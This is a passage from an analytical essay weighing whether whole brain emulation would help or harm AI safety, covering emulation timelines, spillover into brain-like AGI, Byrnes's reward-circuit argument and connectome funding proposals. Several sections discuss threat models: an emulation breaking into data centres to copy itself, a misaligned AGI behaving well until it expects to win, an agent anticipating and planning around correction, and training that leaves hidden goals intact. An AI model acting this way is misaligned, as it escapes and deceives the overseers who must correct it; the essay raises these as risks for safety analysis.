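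Eth thinks the first transition, to emulations, would be fairly mild, because the world already had seven billion human-level minds in 2017 and none had taken it over. Psychologists and psychiatrists could check an emulation for antisocial tendencies. Its messy architecture would make rapid self-improvement difficult, so people would probably have time to stop a dangerous one. He adds that participants in a public debate about whom to copy would all have reason to prefer people more ethical than themselves.

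The emulations would then take on the second transition. Eth argues that if a team of very able, fast-thinking and ethical people could not build AGI safely, ordinary people would be even less likely to manage it. That is hard to dispute if both teams face the same task and conditions, but emulation might change the conditions. Eth recognises this when he discusses Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a world where emulations are cheaper than human workers and companies make huge numbers of copies of whoever is most profitable. Hanson expects the typical emulation to be smarter, more patient, less prone to mistakes and probably more law-abiding than most people today, and these traits would help with AGI. But he also expects much fiercer competition, which could lead companies to skip safeguards, and profit would then matter more than ethics in deciding whom to copy.

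Emulations would cost so much to run that Hanson's world is unlikely to arrive soon. The first ones would probably belong to a government or a very large company, so Eth's argument depends heavily on which organization builds them first and whom it chooses to emulate.

### Slow computers, early scans and stolen computing time

The danger of the first transition may depend on the order in which researchers solve the parts of emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that developing emulations sooner is probably safer, because they would change the world more gradually if processors were still slow. If the neuroscience were solved last, after decades of progress in computing, the first successful team could start thousands of fast copies almost at once. *Uploading Brain into Computer* also recommends doing the research soon, while limited computing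 power is still a natural barrier.

This argument conflicts with Salamon's. Her leader gets 4,000 years of thinking time only if it already has a lot of powerful hardware when emulations arrive, and that hardware would make their arrival abrupt. A defender of emulation can therefore hardly claim both the long thinking time and a gradual arrival.

A gradual arrival may also be becoming less likely. In the forecast that djbinder uses, the world's AI chips could run 2,000 emulations at the end of 2026 and 5,000 a year later. If the stock of chips only doubled every two years from 2026, it could run about four million emulations by 2048, around Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation. Nobody can forecast chip production that far ahead, but Eckersley and Sandberg hoped emulation would arrive before there was a large stock of hardware to run it, and the AI industry is now building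 that stock.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that laboratories should scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. If many scans were already in storage when somebody worked out how to run them, the first population of emulations would be larger and could be more varied. With only one scan available, the first thousand emulations would all be copies of the same person. Salamon worries that a clan of copies could take over by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. A thousand different people would presumably find it harder to act together. But detailed scans might also help engineers build brain-like AGI.

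Computer security matters because an emulation needs processors to run. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their machines, but they expect it to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. An ambitious emulation could break into data centres and copy itself there, or a government could seize other people's machines to run its own workforce of emulations.

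Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on computer security. Openness would probably make emulation safer if computers are secure, but could make things worse if they are hopelessly insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expected security to be achievable, so they favoured open research and open-source software. Theft would be difficult at present costs anyway, because it is hard to use 20,000 AI chips without their owner noticing, but that protection would weaken as emulations became cheaper.

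### The same mistakes, faster

Exact emulations of today's researchers, working under the same pressures, should be just as likely as the originals to build an AGI that escapes control, and if they did, it would happen sooner. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes a similar point about enhanced humans in a discussion of *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He expects smarter people to do better research both on alignment and on making AI more powerful, which would leave the overall situation much as it is now.

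The best reply is that faster thinking would not help alignment research and AGI development equally. An emulation running at five times human speed thinks five times as much in a day, but a month-long experiment on a computer still takes a month. Emulations would therefore speed up theoretical work more than work that requires long waits for results. If alignment depends mostly on theory and building AGI depends mostly on huge training runs, emulations would speed up alignment more. But alignment researchers also learn from experiments on real AI systems, and the more they rely on those experiments, the weaker this reply becomes.

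Extra thinking time helps only if somebody spends it on safety. In Salamon's scenario, the leader uses its 4,000 years to design safeguards. A leader afraid of losing could instead set its emulations to work on AGI to extend its lead, and could call this responsible because it distrusted its rival. Salamon argues that emulation might make such races less likely, since familiar minds would let people set up safety institutions in advance. But she accepts that emulation could also lead to totalitarianism or extinction, and concludes only that it probably improves the odds. Copies of careful people would help most if they had the authority to stop a dangerous project, which emulation technology does not give them.

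### Would a copied mind stay sane and trustworthy?

An emulation might wake up with no body, or only a simulated one. The outside world might seem to move at a fifth of its usual speed, and somebody else would control its off switch. 80,000 Hours doubts that human motives would necessarily survive in such strange circumstances, and points out that plenty of ordinary humans are selfish or cruel anyway. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded person as both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. Even so, it treats a true emulation as mostly aligned and considers the risk well worth taking, given how dangerous it expects AGI to be. Djbinder is more doubtful, arguing that a slightly inaccurate copy might be effectively drunk or insane, and that even a perfect one might not stay trustworthy under such extreme conditions.

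Eth is not very worried about small errors, because brains tolerate small disturbances. But that argument does not address errors in a copy's learning rules, which might change its character only slowly.

Shortcuts would make this worse. Where neuroscientists don't know how part of the brain works, a team could train an ordinary machine-learning system to fill the gap. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that the resulting emulation might act just like a human for 30 seconds, then become less human as its inhuman learning rules took effect. Each gap filled this way would give the team less reason to expect the emulation to have human values.

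Defenders answer that the team could test each copy thoroughly before trusting it. But testing whether a copy stays sane for ten years means running it through ten years of experience. At 1,000 times human speed, that would take less than four days. At five times human speed, it would take two years, half of the four-year lead in Salamon's example. Running more copies would let the team test more situations, but it would not make the ten-year test any faster. So the speed limit also removes much of the advantage in testing.

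Resetting an emulation to an earlier backup removes any harmful change in its character, but also everything it has learned since the backup. A researcher whose employers reset her every week could spend 20 years developing a theory only by leaving notes for the next version of herself. Frequent resets would therefore make emulations easier to keep trustworthy but less able to do long, continuous work.

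A project could better limit the danger from power by giving no single copy control over anything important and having emulations check one another's work. These checks would work better with copies of many different people, because copies of one person share the same blind spots. Eth suggests choosing people from diverse cultures. But a dictator could use the same technology to keep a loyal official as loyal as on the day of the scan. 80,000 Hours warns that people who never age or die could keep a totalitarian regime stable for a very long time.

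Some hopes for emulation go beyond careful research. The same critique of emulation research describes an uploaded person who modifies themselves to become far more intelligent and then prevents an AGI disaster. A team could attempt this without understanding the brain, by making random changes to thousands of copies and keeping the ones that solved problems best. But because the team would be selecting for ability, it could easily miss a change in values. Salamon warns that edited brains can become inhuman quickly. Eth replies that emulations would want to avoid turning into people they did not wish to be. That is probably true at the start, but a person whose values have shifted may no longer see the shift as a problem.

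### Emulated people or inspectable AI

80,000 Hours suggests that emulations might be easier to understand than other AI, because humans have so much experience with human minds. Djbinder argues nearly the opposite, because developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model and will have put much more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI systems by the time anyone builds an emulation.

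We understand people and AI systems in different ways. With a person, we start with a good idea of what they are likely to want and how to recognize a guilty silence. With an AI system, developers can record every internal number, change some of them and run the system again, but they may still be unable to tell from the numbers whether it is honest. An emulation is also software, so its operators could record every simulated neuron, though they would lack AI developers' years of practice in interpreting and retraining their systems. Inspection therefore doesn't clearly make AI more trustworthy than emulations, but the advantage of emulations shrinks as researchers get better at understanding AI.

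Emulations might also help teach AI systems what people value. Eth notes that an AI could learn from human feedback, and that fast emulations could supply much more of it than living people could. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a two-day meeting of about thirty researchers, includes similar ideas for using emulations to give feedback and supervise AI. Djbinder replies that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that interviewing living people costs far less than emulating them and doesn't require killing them to scan their brains.

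The memo puts only a 10% chance on copies of trusted people offering a safety benefit that nobody could get more easily another way. That figure is a guess, and participants at another workshop, described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, were more hopeful. They ranked emulation as potentially neuroscience's most impactful contribution to AI safety, though also the least feasible. Still, djbinder fairly challenges defenders of emulation to name something that an emulation could do and a trusted living person with good AI tools could not. The clearest candidate is doing decades of thinking in a few years, but that would require emulations to run faster than current hardware allows.

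### Resetting a person

Much of the safety case depends on treating emulations in ways that would be criminal if done to other people, such as confining them and erasing months of their lives. If emulations are conscious, these acts are serious wrongs. The philosopher Robert Long told Foresight Institute's workshop that emulations are a relatively easy case for moral concern because they are so similar to us. Emulated animals may also deserve moral concern, and researchers would emulate animals before humans. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of an ethics paper by Sandberg, treats both human and animal emulations as a moral problem.

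Treating emulations decently can conflict with keeping them from becoming dangerous, which affects whether they should come before AGI. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them and also keep them from endangering humanity. If the law protected emulations from involuntary resets, developers would lose some of their best ways to keep emulations trustworthy. Without that protection, society would be mistreating the people it was relying on to build AGI and giving them a reason to turn against it.

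Volunteers could consent before the scan, but a copy that had lived for a year might reasonably withdraw that consent. Salamon concedes that moral objections might rule out the strictest controls. She then relies on the benefits that would remain without those controls, such as longer-term thinking and better cooperation, but these are the most speculative part of her case.

If emulations came before AGI, governments would have to settle these questions without AGI's help, and probably in a hurry. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expect emulations only in the distant future or after AGI, which would give governments more time to decide how to treat them.

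## Would research toward emulation produce brain-like AGI first?

A serious attempt to emulate a human brain would probably produce something useful to AI developers well before it copied a person. Some critics think this spillover outweighs all the benefits emulations could bring to AI safety. The objection is weaker now than when Bostrom raised it, because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have advanced far with little help from neuroscience. It could become stronger again if ordinary AI progress stopped.

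### From part of a brain to an AGI

An emulation needs working models of neurons, including the rules by which they learn, since a copy with fixed connections could not remember a conversation. Researchers will build these models gradually, perhaps starting with an accurate model of one type of neuron, then a patch of cortex, then a whole mouse brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* calls these intermediate results partial brain emulations. The term covers anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron.

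An AI developer could stop short of emulating a person. A copy of a person has to have that person's memories, moods and conscience, but an engineer who wants a better way for AI to learn needs only the brain's learning rules. In the discussion below the essay, its author gives an example of how this could happen. While one team works up from emulating a mouse to emulating a human, another could enlarge the emulated mouse cortex many times over and train it like any other neural network.

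The partial version would also be cheaper to run. A program that used the brain's methods without tracking every synapse might run on a handful of AI chips instead of the 20,000 or so that an emulation needs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* cites an estimate that the brain's useful work amounts to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what one of those chips can do.

Bostrom predicted in The Conversation that research toward emulation would probably lead to brain-like AI before it produced even a crude emulation with a distorted, human-like mind, and that the crude emulation would come before a faithful one. *Superintelligence 27* adds a reason from his book, which is that a copy may need to be more exact to inherit human values than to do useful work.

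Brain-like AGI wouldn't necessarily come first, though. Eth points out that it needs more conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation needs more detailed knowledge and more computing power. A project that gathered detail much faster than it gained conceptual understanding might reach emulation first. Eth supports speeding up emulation only if doing so doesn't make brain-like AGI more likely to come first.

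### The 2011 workshop

After the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published a report on a two-day workshop about whether to speed up emulation. The participants thought brain-like AI would probably arrive before emulation. They also put the chance of a good outcome at about 14% if AI designed from scratch came first, so they had good reason to want an alternative.

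They still advised against accelerating emulation technology. The deciding reason was that it would bring machine superintelligence sooner, which they thought was worse. The same reasoning counts against speeding up any route to AGI, a point the institute's researchers made in their papers. This is compatible with the 2009 workshop poll that favoured emulation, since emulation could be a safer route and still be a bad one to accelerate.

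The report lists many shortcomings in how it collected opinions, so its figures are weak evidence. One reader doubted even the claim that brain-like AI would come first, arguing that a working neuron model is about as far from a brain-like mind as a transistor is from an ordinary AI program. Another replied that neurons are already well suited to building intelligence and that the brain offers a finished design to borrow from. The reply is more convincing for models of whole circuits than for models of single neurons.

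### How dangerous is brain-like AGI?

Spillover matters more if brain-like AGI would be less safe than the AGI engineers would otherwise build. Bostrom thinks it would be, mainly because people could build it without understanding it. In The Conversation, he compares this to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He prefers a mathematical approach, in which programmers would have to understand their system and might prove theorems about how it will behave. He and Eth also worry that a brain-like AGI would have the brain's messiness without its compassion.

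But the leading AI companies are not building the mathematical kind of AGI that Bostrom preferred. In the same article, he objected to brute-force methods for the same reason he objected to brain-like AI, since massive hardware can substitute for insight. LLMs are much closer to brute force than to the mathematical approach, because developers train them with enormous computing power and cannot explain in detail how they work. So brain-like AGI may be no worse than LLMs on the point that made Bostrom distrust it.

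Some people think brain-like AGI could be better than other kinds. In the discussion of the net-harm essay, Byrnes argues that if humans can be nice, a sufficiently human-like AGI can be too, although researchers would first have to work out the innate drives behind human kindness. Another participant expects even a superintelligence derived from an emulated chimpanzee to be better aligned than one made by scaling up language models. The essay's author replies that someone else could by then have used the same research to help build something much less safe.

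LLMs are somewhat human-like because they learn by imitating human writing. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, a speculative proposal by a self-described non-expert, argues that LLMs' thinking becomes less like ours as developers reward them for solving problems. A brain-like AGI rewarded the same way would presumably become less human-like too.

Nobody has good evidence on whether a brain-like AGI would be more dangerous than an LLM of equal ability. It would be less familiar, though, because researchers have spent years testing and monitoring LLMs, and much of that work might not carry over to a system built on different principles.

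### Why getting most of the way could be worse than not starting

According to the essay, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the emulation problem does harm. A project would then be harmful for almost its whole course and do good only at the end. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody can measure how much of the problem is left.

The argument depends on projects getting stuck partway, which the author expects because some parts of the work are harder than others. Some brain regions are harder to reach, some cell types are rare, and the slow changes behind learning are especially hard to observe. More money would speed up the work, but the hardest parts would still be harder than the rest. The author suggests that past attempts to model a single living cell in full are a better guide to the difficulty than the analogy of copying a program from a hard drive that is very hard to access.

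The author doubts that a closed project could reach a human emulation without leaks, because people change jobs and merely knowing that something is possible helps others do it. An emulation built without the learning rules would give AI companies little to take, but the author guesses that if it behaved like a person for only a minute, it would be about as useful as a modern LLM.

The author, who is not a neuroscientist, allows several exceptions. Wiring maps might do more good than harm if nobody is trying to work out how the brain learns. An emulation without learning might be both easy and useful after all. Pieces of a brain might be harder to reuse in AI than the essay supposes. And if another group extracted the brain's learning algorithm first, an emulation project would reveal little else that was dangerous. According to the essay, a company called Flourish is already trying to extract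 that algorithm with $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect data that will help discover "the core algorithm" of the brain.

The author also thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous pieces of a brain soon, so the objection applies mainly to ambitious emulation projects and less to the small field that exists now.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

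Spillover would be smaller if a team could copy a brain without learning how it works. *Against Whole Brain Emulation* quotes Robin Hanson, who compares emulation to running an old program on a new computer. The engineer has to imitate the old processor but needn't know how the program works. Similarly, a team with good models of neurons could copy the brain's large-scale structure from a scan. The paper objects that an imitation processor is usually much simpler than the program it runs, while models of living neurons might be far more complicated than an imitation processor.

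Byrnes rejects the hope that emulation could come first. In his comments on the net-harm essay, he says that even the fastest modern computer could not run Pong, a video game from 1972, in real time if it had to simulate every transistor in the chip. He concludes that people must understand an algorithm's logic before they can emulate it. If so, the knowledge needed for brain-like AGI would come before any emulation. He agrees with the essay that an organisation set up to create human emulations would probably do harm, but he strongly favours some projects to map brain wiring.

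Djbinder's estimate of the chips needed to run an emulation suggests that the Pong comparison is too pessimistic, although the estimate assumes that fairly simple equations capture what each neuron does. So a team may not need to understand the whole brain, but it does need to know how the cells compute and learn. If the brain has an advantage over AI in how its cells learn, copying the brain would reveal that advantage even if the team didn't understand the rest.

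Emulating a brain would not by itself show us how it works. One participant in the discussion points out that developers can already see every activation inside an LLM and still have no theory of how it thinks, which is a good reason to doubt that a brain scan would quickly yield a theory of intelligence. But an engineer wouldn't need a theory to enlarge and train an emulated mouse cortex, and LLM developers have done very well without one.

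*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* suggests simulating a brain's growth from the embryo instead of scanning one. It argues that a useful emulation has to model how neurons form and prune connections anyway. This approach would probably make spillover worse, because it drops scanning, which has little use in AI, and depends entirely on the rules of growth and learning.

### What AI has taken from neuroscience

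The basic idea of a neural network came from biology, but modern AI owes little else to neuroscience. An appendix to djbinder's memo reviews the best-known examples. In temporal-difference learning, a system learns from the gap between what it predicted and what happened next, much as dopamine neurons seem to do. But the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed the method from behavioural psychology and mathematics nearly a decade before Wolfram Schultz's 1997 dopamine finding. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, are the strongest case of borrowing, but even they reuse the same connection strengths across the whole image, which is biologically implausible. The appendix cites Gershman's argument that in the standard examples, ideas have mostly passed from AI to neuroscience.

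Brain research has contributed even less to recent progress. Better training methods, better data and ways of sending each input to a specialised part of the network all came from engineering. Djbinder credits neuroscience with about 20% (on a generous count) of the major advances in the history of AI, 5% of those in the past 15 years and almost none of those in the past five.

The net-harm essay accepts that AI has gained little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to neuroscience not having advanced enough to offer much. That may be true, but the argument then rests on a prediction about what researchers will find in the brain, with no track record to support it.

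### What $100 million would do

Djbinder estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AGI by multiplying two guesses. One is that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, although djbinder considers zero the most likely value. The other is that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, which the appendix puts at $1–2 billion. The money would then bring AGI closer by

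3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

The low estimate is 0.2 days, and the high estimate, which allows for a sudden breakthrough, is 4 days. If neuroscience has a 20% chance each decade of supplying something AI developers were missing, and this saves them five years, the expected saving is one year per decade, which would raise neuroscience's share of AI progress to 10%.

These inputs are rough. The memo's main text puts spending on all basic neuroscience at only $0.5 billion a year, which would raise the central estimate to about two days. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats emulation funding like any other neuroscience funding, while the spillover argument holds that emulation research is unusually risky because it aims at the brain's learning rules. If a $100 million project had a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by two years, it would bring AGI forward by about a week on average.

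$100 million is a small part of the cost of emulation. Schons's expected range for the cost of the first human emulation includes $20 billion, and at djbinder's rate, spending that much would bring AGI forward by about five months. Extrapolating in a straight line that far is very unreliable, but it shows that the whole project could have a non-negligible effect even if one grant doesn't.

Losing even 0.8 days may not be negligible compared with the benefit. Djbinder's figures imply that spending $100 million before AGI would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0003 percentage points. Suppose a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, the guess based partly on Toby Ord's estimates. Losing 0.8 days would then raise the risk by about 0.002 points, roughly seven times as much as the spending would lower it. Both numbers are too uncertain to base a decision on,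 but if the harm is small enough to ignore, the benefit is too.

Better brain data might also change who can build AGI. Training a leading LLM takes a huge budget, so regulators have only a few companies to watch. If brain research revealed a method that needed far less computing power, many more people could use it. Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results. An estimate of how many days brain research would speed up AGI doesn't include this risk.

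### What the success of language models changes

In 2014, Bostrom listed several paths to AGI and said nobody knew which would get there first. By 2026, LLMs are far ahead, and they borrow little from the brain. If they lead to AGI within ten years, emulation research will hardly have time to produce anything AI companies want. Early emulations might not offer those companies much anyway. Byrnes considers LLMs a kind of low-fidelity emulation because they reproduce what people already know, and he would worry only about copying how the brain works out something new. As AI systems do more original research, companies would have less to gain even from copying that ability.

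One participant in the discussion of the net-harm essay concludes that spillover mostly doesn't matter. In their view, it would do no harm if governments banned AGI research, and without a ban, companies would build superintelligence whatever neuroscientists did. The author replies that spillover would matter a great deal under a ban. Enforcers would struggle to track theoretical work and small experiments, and emulation research would keep producing new ideas about how to build intelligence. The author adds that anyone who expects an emulation to outthink AI must believe that the brain has some ability AI lacks, and that an unfinished emulation would make that ability available to AI companies first.

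This is a strong reply to people who want emulations to be more capable than AI, but a weaker one to those who only want them to be trustworthy. A copy of a careful person could be valuable for its character even if AI developers had nothing left to learn from the brain. For people who want only trustworthiness, the success of LLMs removes most of the harm from spillover.

But a human emulation can come before AGI only if AI progress stalls or governments halt it, probably for decades. A long stall would suggest that LLMs lack something important, and engineers would look for it in the brain. During an enforced halt, governments would find it especially hard to police a brain-like method that needed few chips. Spillover into AGI is therefore a minor worry if AI continues on its present course, but a serious one if emulation has a chance of arriving first. Even then, it is a worry only if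 the brain learns in some way that AI developers have not already discovered.

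## Which brain research would help safety more than it speeds AGI?

Research on the circuits behind human drives, such as compassion, probably has the best chance of helping safety more than it speeds up AGI, while research on how the cortex learns probably has the worst. Steven Byrnes has made this argument in the most detail. The argument matters most if future AGI works like a brain, and much less if AGI is developed from LLMs.

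### Two systems in one brain

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system and a steering system. The learning system consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. In his theory, it starts out knowing almost nothing, like a neural network before training, and gradually learns a model of the world and how to act in it. Engineers who understood how it does this might be able to build AGI.

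The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution fixed most of its circuits in advance. It controls innate reflexes and also sends the learning system signals that mark pain as bad, for example, and eating when you're hungry as good. AI researchers would call this a reward function, the part of a program that scores what an agent does so that the agent can learn to score higher. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses the game-playing program AlphaZero to show how much the reward function matters. AlphaZero learns to win when programmers give it +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the same program becomes very good at losing if they swap the signs.

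Byrnes thinks all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering system. This raises the question of how a few fixed circuits could react to something as abstract as injustice. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist you admire, even though the hypothalamus doesn't represent the concept of a scientist.

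Byrnes proposes that the learning system contains circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the steering system is about to do. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. A baby laughs when the steering system detects a little danger in a situation that is safe overall, as in tickling. An assessor learns which patterns of activity in the cortex tend to come just before laughter. Years later, a joke produces a similar pattern, the assessor predicts laughter, and the steering system responds to that prediction even though it cannot recognize jokes itself.

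Some evidence supports parts of this. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect to find detailed evolved instructions. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and push the animal to seek company. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which fits the idea that a brain trains itself with many different signals.

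Byrnes's advice about research doesn't depend on his full theory. It requires only that social drives depend on innate circuits that scientists can study separately from learning in the cortex. The mouse results support this, but nothing here shows that Thought Assessors exist or that the cortex starts out blank. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to reject the blank cortex.

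### Why Byrnes wants the steering system first

If neuroscientists work out the cortex first, programmers could build a powerful learner, but they would have to write its reward function without knowing what makes people kind. The learner would not become kind by itself. Byrnes points out that a program like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, acts at random forever if its reward is always zero.

Writing a good reward function is also harder than it looks. A programmer who wants to punish an AI for lying can punish only the lies that somebody detects, which in effect punishes getting caught. Byrnes considers high-functioning sociopaths proof that a mind can be very competent without caring about others.

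If scientists understood the steering system first, programmers would at least have one working example of a reward function that sometimes produces compassion. Byrnes would like a very long gap between that and anyone understanding the cortex. He also wants the cortex to be understood at a later date, mainly to give alignment researchers more time. A delay might let some other kind of AGI arrive first, but he doesn't consider this a strong reason for or against delay.

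Byrnes thinks current research favors work that would speed AGI over work that would help safety. By his account, almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, but rarely how the brain computes that signal. AI research has the same gap. Byrnes guesses that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, would spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be.

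Scientists study the cortex more than the hypothalamus and brainstem partly because it is easier. Its structure is fairly uniform, so a discovery about one patch may apply to the rest. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits that have to be studied one by one, and scientists mostly do so only when a circuit is relevant to a disease. For example, they know a lot about the circuits for hunger because of obesity.

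Recent funding from Astera, the research institute where Byrnes is a research fellow, fits his description. In December 2025, Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's work on how the brain produces perception and thought. Two months later, its co-founder McCaleb (2026) announced over $1 billion for brain-inspired AGI research over the coming decade in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. The two sums may overlap. McCaleb wants the resulting AGI to be safe and aligned, but the problems he assigns to George's team all concern the learning system: continual learning, memory and working out which actions earned a reward. Astera also favours open science, so a breakthrough there could reach every AI developer.

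### The disagreement with Dileep George

Byrnes had already tried to persuade George to work on alignment first, while George was at Google DeepMind. The two agree about a lot, including their expectation that AGI will come from something like the cortex's learning algorithm. George has compared LLMs to airships and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers.

In an interview, George suggested that AGI would develop gradually, so people would notice problems and adapt. Byrnes replied that nobody would be watching for most of that time. Few politicians or even AI researchers follow George's papers now. Once a brain-like algorithm clearly beat LLMs, it might become dangerous within a couple of years, or even immediately, because companies could run it straight away in the data centres they had built for LLMs. A misaligned AGI that was good at planning would also behave well until it expected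 to win, so the danger could grow without visible trouble.

Byrnes expanded this last point in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), his revised essay series. Reinforcement learning researchers train an agent, watch what it does and, if they don't like its behavior, switch it off, change something and try again. This works well until an agent is clever enough to anticipate the correction and plan around it.

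That is a strong argument against relying on trial and error, but a weaker one for delaying research on the cortex, because nobody can predict what a reward function will do without knowing something about the learner it trains. Byrnes answers that scientists already know enough about the brain's algorithms to make progress on alignment, and that finer details of the cortex would hardly help. He may be right, but nobody can check until a brain-like learner exists.

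### What a wiring map would reveal

A connectome of the cortex is mostly a record of what one animal has learned. Byrnes compares it to the connection strengths inside a trained neural network, from which you can infer only indirectly how the training worked. Neuroscientists have also published so many papers on the cortex's structure that he expects another map to add little. Much of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem is innate, and a map would show the circuits that produce drives. He therefore supports connectomics as a way to improve safety, although he wants the cortex to remain a mystery for as long as possible. He says he would trade 20 papers based on fMRI brain scans for one that traces where neurons send their fibres.

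His claim about the cortex depends on how many brains people map. A team might be able to infer the learning rules from brain maps from hundreds of animals that had learned different things, but this would be much harder with only a handful of maps.

A map alone would not explain compassion either. Researchers would need to know which chemical signals each neuron responds to, interpret the circuits, and test their interpretations in experiments. Byrnes would prefer human data because he suspects our social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. A human connectome would also make emulation more realistic, which he counts as a benefit.

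He wrote that it was not crazy to hope for complete primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of the fruit fly brain told him this was too hopeful, and that even a decade or so for a mouse connectome was somewhat optimistic. Primate connectomes might follow within a few decades. The obstacles are that imaging methods don't yet scale and that people still have to correct the software's tracing.

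Byrnes replied that he had meant only that such dates were possible, and that new ways of labelling neurons might remove much of the work. This is a weak defence of the dates. The objection counts most against the hope of getting human data, and leaves Byrnes relying on small animals whose social drives may differ a lot from ours.

### A $150 million plan to map five brains

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, proposes that the US Congress pay for complete connectomes of five small mammals. The project would cost $150 million over five years, with about $50 million for equipment and $100 million for running costs. A temporary non-profit organisation would do the work, publish everything and then close.

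They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives. Two are laboratory mice, one male and one female. The prairie vole forms lasting pairs, the tree shrew is more closely related to primates and very territorial, and the naked mole-rat lives in highly cooperative colonies. Circuits they all share might be basic to mammalian social behavior, while the differences might explain why voles bond with a partner and mice don't. Researchers who studied only one species could easily mistake its peculiarities for general principles.

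The team would use the newer methods behind Schons's low estimate for a mouse brain (swollen tissue, molecular tags and light microscopes) and check samples with electron microscopes. Marblestone and Payne want AI developers to use the finished maps as a reference when they design reward systems. Developers now train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne think this shapes outward behavior but may leave hidden goals unchanged.

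The schedule is very ambitious. The team would release a pilot map of ten cubic millimetres in the first year and a map of a whole male mouse brain, about 500 cubic millimetres, by the end of the second. The budget works out at $30 million a brain, while Schons thinks one mouse might take about $100 million and five years. Both writers also have a stake in the idea, since Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing cheaper mapping methods, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that set up E11.

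The plan follows Byrnes's reasoning about what to map, but not his preferred order. The team would finish mapping the male mouse's whole brain, including the cortex, before concentrating on reward circuits in the third year. Marblestone and Payne also advertise benefits for brain-inspired computer chips, the kind of spillover Byrnes would want to avoid. A safer version would map the hypothalamus and brainstem of all five animals first and leave the cortex until later. That version would be less useful to other neuroscientists, though, so Congress would be harder to persuade.

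Timing is a problem for either version. djbinder thinks AGI will probably arrive in five to ten years, and a project that started in 2027 would finish around 2032, which is within that period. Researchers would then still have to work out what the circuits do.

### Brain data, digital twins and interpretability

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* covers a wider range of research and favors ideas that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do. One of its proposals, inferring the brain's reward functions from behavior and brain data, is close to Byrnes's. Three others would not require understanding the steering system.

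One option is to train AI on recordings of human brain activity. Researchers record people's brains while they look at pictures or listen to speech, and give the same material to an AI system. They then adjust the system so that it represents things as similar when the human brain does. They hope the AI will form more human-like concepts and apply them more sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

Brain recordings might also contain evidence of human values that is missing from ratings, such as doubt or discomfort that someone never mentioned when choosing between two answers. But someone who believes a lie may be comfortable with it, so an AI trained to produce signs of comfort in the brain could still learn to deceive. LLMs also already learn much about human values from writing.

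Training AI on brain data would probably also speed up AGI if it worked as well as its supporters hope. The roadmap lists learning from very few examples among the benefits of brain data, and McCaleb lists the same ability among those AI still lacks on the way to AGI.

The second proposal is to build digital twins of sensory systems. A team trains a network to predict how neurons in, say, the visual cortex respond to images, then studies the network to find out why animals' vision is so hard to fool. AI vision can fail on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake.

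Researchers have already built a model of this kind for the mouse visual cortex. They applied it to a cubic millimetre of tissue for which they had recordings from more than 70,000 neurons and a map of over 500 million synapses. This is good evidence that twins are feasible, but not that copying a mouse's visual system makes an AI safer. More reliable vision would help a badly motivated robot as much as a well-motivated one.

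The third is to use neuroscientists' methods to find out what goes on inside AI systems. A neuroscientist records from cells, disturbs some of them and watches how behavior changes. AI researchers can do the same more easily with an artificial network. The roadmap cites interpretability methods inspired by neuroscience as one of the few cases where neuroscience has already helped AI safety.

Byrnes supports this work but doubts that it could make brain-like AGI safe. Some of what the AGI knew might be impossible to put into words, like the habits of a charismatic salesperson. Developers would have to examine millions of items, which would keep changing as the AGI learned. A company that paused its AGI to inspect it would also fall behind a careless rival. Constant change is a much smaller problem for LLMs whose knowledge stops changing when training ends.

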